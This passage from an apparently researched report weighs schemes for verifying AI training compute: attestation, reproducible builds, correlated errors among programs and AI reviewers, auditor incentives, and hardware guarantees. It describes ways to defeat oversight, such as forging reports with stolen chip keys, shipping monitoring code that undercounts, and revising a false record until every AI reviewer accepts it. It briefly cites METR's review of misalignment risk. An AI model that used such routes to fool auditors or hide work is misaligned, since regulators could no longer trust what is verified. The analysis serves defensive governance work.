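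The developer might try to save effort by signing all 2,500 reports with one stolen key. But Intel's certificate ties the key to one processor's identifier, so a verifier with a list of the expected processors would notice the duplicates. A developer who needed to hide only a small amount of work might need to compromise only a few servers, which would leave inspectors much less evidence to find.

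### Checking a measurement without being able to rebuild the code

Even if nobody tampers with a chip, the verifier needs to know which program its measurement stands for. The measurement is a string of characters, and nobody can work out the program from it, so an auditor has to compile the source code and get exactly the same measurement. Programmers call this a reproducible build.

In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tested how often outsiders can do this across 115 TEE deployments, taken from a public list of SGX projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces.

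| Result | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Examined | 115 |
| Lacked source code, a reference to compare with, or both | 88 |
| Had both | 27 |
| Compiled successfully | 25 |
| Reproduced from public documents | 7 |
| Reproduced with the developers' help | 3 |

In total, 105 of the 115 (91%) were not reproducible, often for mundane reasons. One Microsoft project, for example, matched its published measurement only after the developers revealed which folder they had compiled it in. Outsiders could not reproduce Secret's SGX version at all, even though its source code was public, because the production build included a signature from an undisclosed key.

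Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who maintain SGX projects, and ten said that reproducibility was neither a priority nor something they considered during development. One of the 12 objected to treating it as an optional extra, calling it an assumption rather than a feature.

SGX accounts for 95 of the 115 deployments in the sample, and 27% were academic projects, whose developers may never have intended anyone to rely on them. None of the academic projects was reproducible, but only 12% of the rest were. Software designed for reproducible builds did better, with three successes among seven non-academic projects. The study did not examine programs for monitoring AI training, so its finding that 91% of deployments were not reproducible is a warning about current habits rather than a forecast for those programs.

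The seven AI auditors could receive a valid report from every server, with each measurement matching the value published by the company that wrote the monitoring program. If they cannot rebuild the program from its source code, they know only that the servers loaded what the company released. The release might differ from the source code they reviewed, by accident or because the company added a way to undercount computing. All seven would sign in good faith, with the company as their shared vendor.

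If the build is reproducible, one competent auditor could expose the difference by compiling the code and publishing the result for the others to check. Wilde and colleagues found that better documentation would solve most of the problems whose causes they could identify, so an AI agreement could reasonably require reproducible builds for approval. They also describe a proposal to compile the program inside a TEE, which would attest to the result. Auditors would then depend less on the publisher, but they would have to trust the chip that attested to the build.

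## Whether separate programs, AI reviewers and audit firms make the same mistakes

The seven AI auditors could reach the same wrong total even if they shared no vendor and each wrote its own program for counting the computing used, ran it on its own machines and hired its own staff. This is because some mistakes are easier to make than others. Software engineers ran a large test of this in the 1980s, and researchers have recently repeated it with AI.

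### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls and Swedish railway signalling each used a pair of separately written programs. The case for the method depends on the programs failing independently, so that few inputs cause more than one of them to fail.

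*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran it on one million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

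Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Californian program failed on all of the same inputs. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

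Many of the shared mistakes came from gaps in understanding. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer checked for only one of these values. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in close cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove individual slips but leave common misunderstandings.

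Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 0.004% on average, an improvement of roughly 17 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have failed on about 0.0001%, an improvement of roughly 600 times. An engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the safety of using three programs.

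The method's main proponents, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, objected that the programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. They cited their own experiment, where they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue for counting failures on the same input rather than identical faults, because quite different faults can make programs fail together and defeat voting. The UCLA team had not published the failure rates needed to test whether its programs failed independently. The best evidence in the reply is a NASA-led study in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. It examined 20 programs from four universities, developed with methods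 close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Some of the criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment is valid. The programmers were students, the programs were short, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used. An auditor's program for counting computation would have different difficult cases, such as a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier snapshot, and nobody knows how often programs written by separate teams would fail on the same ones.

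Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. The 48 programs that passed the entry test were written in three programming languages by models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, where 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

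Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is still useful because it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

### How often AI models give the same wrong answer

Auditors may also use language models to read a training run's records, which could be too long for people to read. Some proposed audit facilities would use AI agents as inspectors. If seven audit firms each bought a model from a different company, their committee would seem diverse.

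Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. On Helm the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

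Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from Writer, gave matching wrong answers more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An auditor who compared only the suppliers' names would have counted the models as independent.

A matching rate above chance does not prove that models share training data or methods. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests. In that test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The matching rate also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. A reviewer who must accept or reject a declaration can be wrong in only one way, so the important figure is how often two reviewers both accept a false declaration.

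Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

Chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors are correlated with ρ = 0.36, they both accept 9.8%. Replacing one reviewer with a less similar model, so that ρ falls to 0.26, lowers the figure to 8.2%. But if the new model is also less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%, almost as high as with the original pair.

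### The effect of a shared provider

Models from the same company make more similar mistakes, but the difference is often small. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, coming from the same company raised the rate at which two models' mistakes matched by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, after allowing for factors such as accuracy.

Three studies from 2026 measured how strongly models' errors correlate within and across families (groups of related models, usually from one company). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 recent models on two sets of questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read judgements from the internal activity of 15 models whose internal workings are open to researchers.

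| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| SynthAVE | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The last row shows that a lower correlation can make little difference to how often two models accept the same false claim. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind of classifier, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. This was partly because two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Without them, the cross-family pairs had an advantage of about one percentage point with the first classifier and none with the second.

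Buying from separate companies therefore seems to be a weak defence against honest mistakes. It is still worthwhile because two companies are harder to break into or bribe than one.

### Whether better models fail more alike

Two large studies from 2025 found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' results for HELM, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a matching rate about 13 points higher than two average models. That is about six times the effect of coming from the same company.

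*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers are after correcting for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of them by chance. If the observed figure is 91%, which is halfway between chance and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for how confident each model is. The paper sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each one only with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

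Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. If a developer used a model to help prepare its declaration, an auditor's model that resembled the developer's might also judge the declaration too leniently.

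Later results are mixed. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would by chance, but the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best models it tested, Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models.

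The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Both 2025 studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, where strong models may tend to choose the most plausible wrong option when they make a mistake. Coding problems don't come with a list of options. The later studies also covered far fewer models, and the low correlation between Claude and Gemini comes from only 62 tasks. Auditors would have to measure how similar their models' mistakes are on training records, because neither result can safely be assumed to apply there.

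### What a panel's agreement is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes by the effective-size formula. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

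This test treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and many items were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. Ambiguity does not explain most of the result, though. Kohli estimates that item difficulty accounts for only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on each of the study's three sets of language questions.

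Such panels often fail to beat their best member. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat each of its 21 judges, despite being worth only about 2.6 votes. Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five AI-written programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. The share was less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. A panel can still be useful to someone who does not know in advance which member is best.

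At least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. The same could happen in an audit committee that needs five of its seven members to approve a statement. If two members notice a hidden training run and five miss it, the statement passes. A regulator could instead treat any reasoned objection as grounds for investigation, though this would cause more false alarms.

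That rule would not help when every member is wrong. Chen also gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on only about 2.3% of problems. With 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, which is still above the prediction. An assessor who measures only how often pairs of reviewers fail together may therefore underestimate how often all of them do.

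Auditors of a secret training run would have no answer key to reveal such failures. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each reviewer about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For example, an auditor could ask a model whether a run used more computing than the agreed limit, and later ask whether it stayed within the limit. If two reviewers say yes to both, they must share an error. On the researchers' harder datasets, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could prove an error in up to 11%. It can't detect reviewers who consistently believe the same falsehood, and those may be the most dangerous because their answers look exactly like correct ones.

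### Auditors and the firms that pay them

Separate audit firms can also make the same false statement because they have the same reason to. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

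For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors a bonus for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the reforms were combined, the main comparison cannot separate the effect of the payment source from the effects of the repeated measurements and the bonus.

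Each of the Gujarat auditors could expect to lose business by reporting the truth, and that was enough to push their errors in the same direction, even without a shared vendor or an agreement among themselves. A developer that chose and paid all seven members of an AI committee would likewise be a common cause of failure, even if the members used different tools and never spoke to one another. Paying members from a central fund and assigning them at random would weaken the developer's influence, but only a few firms may have the skills to audit a frontier training run, and a developer could still hire them for other work.

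Honest and well-motivated reviewers also depend on what the developer lets them see. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting on unintended aims. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

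Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Seven reviewers with only the public report would have had less reason for doubt, and they might well have agreed with one another, but only because they had all read the same selection of evidence. Even with its greater access, METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

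### From test questions to a training run

These studies differ in what they show about the causes of shared error. Knight and Leveson's programmers all received the same accurate specification and had no reason to cheat, so their coincident failures mostly reflect the difficulty of the problem. The AI studies measure how errors overlap on questions with known answers, without establishing why. The Gujarat experiment changed the auditors' incentives and could compare their reports with fresh measurements. None of the studies involved a committee checking a real frontier training run, so their correlations cannot simply be used to calculate such a committee's risk of forgery.

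The AI studies probably understate the danger from a dishonest developer in one respect. Their questions were fixed in advance, but a developer can choose which records to present. If the auditors used commercial models, the developer could buy access to all seven and privately revise a false record until every model accepted it. Even if the models failed together on only 5% of ordinary records, the developer would be searching for records that fooled them all.

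Human auditors have some protection that the models in these tests lacked, because they can visit the site, ask for records the developer did not expect to provide, and question its staff. To find out how much this helps, researchers could repeat measurements as was done in Gujarat. They could plant known violations in the records of a practice run, give the records to all seven members, and count how many members miss each violation. The number of violations missed by at least five members would be a more direct estimate of the committee's weakness than any correlation between their answers on a general test.

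## Proposals for attesting AI training compute, and what their attesters would share

Demand for attested statements about AI training grew in 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware company that builds such tools, says a pacing agreement might need someone to check, for example, that a cluster only runs finished models and trains no new ones, that the model in use has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data.

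Other requests are for outside testing, such as Anthropic's call for independent evaluators, or for rules on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* starts from a draft international agreement that would halt the development of superintelligence by controlling chips and restricting research. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on past cooperation between the two countries to explore how far they could verify AI commitments together.

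The main schemes for meeting these requests differ in what they measure, who signs, and whom a rival state would have to trust.

### Certificates signed by the AI chips

Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, in which the developer's own AI chips sign a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. It would work roughly like this:

1. The chip starts up through secure boot, which lets it run only approved system software.
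2. The developer loads a training job and declares which parts of memory will hold the model and the data.
3. The system software compares the declaration with what the chip actually runs, or logs data for a later comparison.
4. The chip signs the result with a private key that its owner cannot read.

Each chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued, to prevent a developer from deleting an inconvenient one. The verifier could also add up the chip-hours on all the certificates. If 20,000 chips run for 120 days, they provide 57.6 million chip-hours. Certificates that cover only 50 million would leave 7.6 million unexplained, enough to run the whole cluster for about 16 days.

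A rival state would have to trust whoever approves the system software, usually the hardware vendor. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier might take over approving it if the vendor's old keys were revoked. The rival would also have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and to believe that nobody had extracted a key from the chip, as researchers have done with server processors. Most hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion, so the states might be tempted to keep relying on chips they knew to be flawed.

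A limited version of these certificates already exists as open-source software. Recognising model weights that a developer has disguised is still unsolved.

### Six layers and the chip designer they have in common

Workload certificates belong to the first of six "layers" that Baker and colleagues propose. Two more use separate devices: network taps that record samples of the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent and say each could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully.

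The value of six layers depends on that independence. If each of the three technical layers has a 30% chance of missing a violation and they fail independently, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. An additional 10% chance that one flaw makes all three miss it raises the figure to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12%.

These percentages are invented, but the technical appendices of Baker and colleagues suggest where such a flaw could lie. In the sensor layer, the verifier uses the chips' power consumption to estimate how much work they did. This requires knowing the chips' true performance, and a dishonest designer could publish false specifications. In the same layer, the verifier repeats samples of the declared training. If it does this on the same kind of chip, a hidden function in the hardware could falsify the repeat too. Even with a network tap, the verifier has to know what the chip's instructions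 really do.

As partial remedies, the verifier could compare new chips with familiar ones, cut open a random sample to examine the circuits, or ask the developer to convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware. Simulating a chip in software would avoid the suspect hardware altogether, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing.

The layers that rely on people do not depend on the chip designer. OpenAI's published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, excluding Microsoft's staff, and a developer hiding a violation would have to keep many such people quiet or uninformed. This protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research. For now, adding a good whistleblower programme to a technical layer probably reduces common-cause failure more than adding a second technical layer would.

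### A second processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. The combination is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can count the AI chip's operations instead of relying on that chip to report them. Guarantee processors across a cluster then combine their counts into a signed claim, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its signing key.

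*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion report on engineering, separates claims about the past from promises about the future. Tampering only needs to leave visible evidence when the claim is about past training, but for a promise about future use, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that FlexHEG parts built into new AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. A faster option is to replace the network interface controller, which connects the chip to the rest of the cluster, with one that inspects the traffic. The verifier would then have to trust the designer of the guarantee processor rather than the internal workings of the AI chip, but the guarantee processor could be simple and open to inspection, unlike an advanced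 AI chip.

The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), addresses the problem of a shared supplier directly. Two rival blocs would each design and make their own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock down if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. This might raise the cost of the added security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip.

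This design is a two-of-two committee in hardware, and it has the usual weakness in liveness because a fault in either processor stops the AI chip. Both processors also follow the same specification, so a mistake in it could cause the same error in both, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs. The part that compares the outputs also needs protection, and Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc.

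To catch sabotage in the factory, inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be only about 10%. Sampling therefore works best against cheating on the scale of a large training run. It would not catch a flaw in the approved design, since every device in the sample would match that design.

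### Runs that start only when every party signs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a more direct form of control, in which several parties share the "start switch" for a large training run, and the run begins only after they sign. The paper calls the idea speculative and warns that it could give enormous power to anyone with a veto.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a possible way to enforce such approvals. Each chip receives a licence for a certain amount of computing, signed with the regulators' private keys. The chip tracks how much computing it does and halts when it reaches the licensed amount. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests storing the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can change, so that the chip can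 recognise counterfeit licences. But if someone stole the matching private key, the provider could not simply load a new public key onto chips already in use.

This scheme looks the most like a bridge, because a machine acts automatically once it has enough valid signatures. But the signatures permit a future run and do not attest to anything that has happened. The approvers still need evidence that the developer's plan is accurate and that the chips later follow it, so they would have to combine approval with one of the other schemes.

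Aarne and Petrie compare two voting rules for changing what FlexHEG devices allow. If all the approvers must sign, any of them can block a change. Under an M-of-N rule, a group of states could outvote another and, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly by the outvoted state. A state would need N − M + 1 votes to block such a change alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto.

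If permissions expire every few months, one approver's veto could shut down everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider letting a smaller group extend the old rules. Suppose three approvers must all sign new rules, but any one can sign an extension. All three might agree to stricter rules while one secretly extends the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needs two signatures, no approver can do this alone, but any two can threaten to withhold an extension unless the third meets their demands.

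One suggested remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so nobody can secretly issue two conflicting permissions. The keys would then depend on the same kind of hardware as the chips the approvers govern, and a single flaw could expose both.

No prototype of multi-party approval exists, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and nobody has settled who would keep the keys or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses a related idea, splitting a model among several parties so that none can train it alone. The paper calls the version based on trusted execution environments hypothetical.

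### Saved records and partial replay

The proposal to check training by repeating parts of it for a regulator goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software on the chip would save snapshots of the model's weights at intervals and record a hash of each. Inspectors would collect these records from a sample of chips and ask the developer which training run each snapshot came from. They would then repeat parts of that run on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. If declared runs account for all the chips' time, the chips had no time left for a prohibited run.

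The later paper *OVIG* makes the procedure more exact. The task fixes the order of the training data before the run begins. The developer saves the training state at regular points and, when training ends, publishes a short cryptographic commitment to all the saved states. The committee picks the intervals to replay only after that, so the developer cannot alter the saved states to suit the selection.

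*ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers companies that fine-tune models for clients, shows that restarting training exactly requires a developer to save the model's weights, the state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights), the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. The auditor may inspect the model and the data used in each step. A client would expect that access, but a rival state is unlikely to get it, so proposals for international use rely on a jointly trusted cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such a cluster "a tall order".

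*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which tested replay on small reinforcement-learning systems, explains that a successful replay can show that a record is unaltered and reproducible, but not that the claimed training produced it or that the logging program recorded the training accurately. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that a developer might construct a plausible record of training that never took place, and they are unsure which extra tests would rule this out.

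The auditors' signing rule also affects whether a false record is caught. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments, the developer has falsified ten, and each of seven auditors replays 50 segments chosen separately at random. If replaying a false segment always exposes it, each auditor has about a 40% chance of finding one, and the chance that at least one auditor does is about 97%. But under a five-of-seven rule, the statement fails only if at least three auditors refuse to sign. If the auditors don't share their findings, the chance that at least three find a false segment is only about 59%. An auditor who finds one should therefore be able to stop the process by showing it to the others, who can replay it themselves.

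All these figures also assume that the replay program, which the auditors may share, does not accept false segments.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say inspections could begin immediately if states gave access, and argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. The inspectors sign the findings, and a rival state has to trust the inspectors, their equipment and the completeness of their list of sites.

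*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests placing auditors permanently inside high-risk organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets states demand short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, but none has ever done so. Members of an AI agreement could have the same right and be just as reluctant to accuse one another.

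The same paper proposes that organisations regularly submit statements signed by five or more employees from different divisions, confirming that no restricted research is under way. By bridge standards, the signers are a single party, as at Force Bridge, because they all work for the same employer. But each employee has their own conscience and legal risks, and each additional signer is another possible whistleblower. The statements would help expose lies inside the organisation but would be weak as independent confirmation.

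Inspection has its own limits. Counting chips does not reveal what they compute, and visits are too labour-intensive to provide continuous monitoring.

### What the attesters would share

In the table below, D marks a dependence documented in the proposals or in reviews of them, and I marks one inferred from how the scheme works.

| Shared dependence | Chip certificates | FlexHEG | Multi-party approval | Replayed records | On-site inspection |
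|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Yes (D) | Yes if built in, less if retrofitted (D) | Yes, because the chip enforces the licence (D) | Yes, if auditors replay on the same kind of chip (D) | Only for chip identifiers and specifications (I) |
| Foundry, the factory that makes the chips | Yes (D) | Yes, for the guarantee processors (D) | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | Only for production records (I) |
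| Firmware signer | Usually the chip vendor (D) | The approving states (D) | Usually the chip vendor (D) | Yes, if firmware saves the snapshots (D) | None for counting chips (I) |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Has physical access to the chips (D) | Has physical access to the enclosures (D) | Has physical access to the chips (I) | Host of the jointly trusted cluster (D) | Controls access to the site (D) |
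| Checking software | System software on every chip (D) | Standard software on every device (D) | Programs for assessing requests (I) | Replay program (I) | Camera and seal software (I) |
| Source of logs | The AI chips (D) | The guarantee processors (D) | The developer's plan (I) | The developer (D) | The developer's declarations and the inspectors' own counts (D) |

Chip certificates, licences and firmware snapshots could all depend on firmware signed by the same chip vendor. If they do, a committee that combined all three would have less protection than three independent schemes would provide. Retrofitted FlexHEG devices and on-site inspection overlap much less, so they make a better pair. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes an alternative that doesn't rely on any jointly trusted chip.

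The foundry is the hardest dependence to avoid. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so chips from competing designers may come from the same factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a state could not realistically modify thousands of finished chips one by one, and that the more serious threat is a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging, which would spread through a whole production run.

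Such a backdoor would be hard to add secretly. A person with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several levels of approval, and that many people in the company learn of the change. There is therefore much stronger evidence for the dependence on one foundry than for the likelihood that anyone could exploit it.

### How ready the schemes are

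The fullest recent survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | On-site inspection, export controls, cloud billing records |
| Near-term | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training by replay, FlexHEG claims |
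| Speculative | Multi-party approval of training runs |

The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Work that began in January 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The survey's ratings are based on published work and default to the more cautious view where sources disagree, so they could miss secret progress by companies or governments.

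Scher and Thiergart also concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported a much wider range of expert opinion on hardware that could verify claims between states, from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Petrie and Aarne had wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

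*How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposed agreements or verification plans in July 2026. Seven included the older method, on-site inspection, while only three included replaying declared work. Four required an authority's approval before training.

Two companies have begun small pilots. Amodo is building a system that uses network taps to check work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips by recomputing it. Lucid Computing runs a test site with Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Because both pilots use Nvidia hardware, they will provide little evidence on whether a scheme still works when the attesters use chips from different designers.

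### Why having few suppliers also helps

The concentration of suppliers that creates common-cause failures also makes an agreement more practical, because only a few firms need to cooperate. *How to Catch a GPU* lists three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and one maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a chip to its memory. Inspectors at these firms' sites could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, the states could stop production.

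Factory inspections cannot account for chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

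*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the supplier concentration could fade before the slower mechanisms are ready, as China invests heavily in its own chip industry. More independent factories would reduce the risk of one backdoor affecting everyone but make chips harder to track.

States can use the concentration of chip suppliers without trusting everything the suppliers produce. Rival inspectors can count finished chips in the same factory and check each other's counts. Trusting the chips' later records of a training run is much harder, because it requires knowing what happens inside the chips. A sensible agreement would rely on the few suppliers for chip counts, but would not rely on them alone for evidence about training runs.

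### Testing the comparison with bridges

Bridge failures are a better guide to how an AI committee might come to sign a false statement than to the consequences. An AI committee holds no reserve that a thief could empty in minutes, and auditors who sign monthly would have several chances to notice a problem during a long training run.

They can also recheck old evidence when somebody discovers a flaw, if they kept that evidence. A bridge committee can return to the complete public record of both blockchains, but the traffic inside an AI cluster is too large to store. Baker and colleagues put the traffic at a server's network connection at around 100 gigabytes a second. A run on 2,500 servers for 120 days could produce about 2.6 billion terabytes if every connection were fully used. Auditors would have to keep hashes and samples, so investigators could later examine only what the auditors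 had chosen to save.

A state also has reason to fear exposure, and Aarne and Petrie model how far this would deter cheating between two rival powers. If one cheats and is discovered, the agreement collapses and both race to build the strongest AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The agreement is stable if:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

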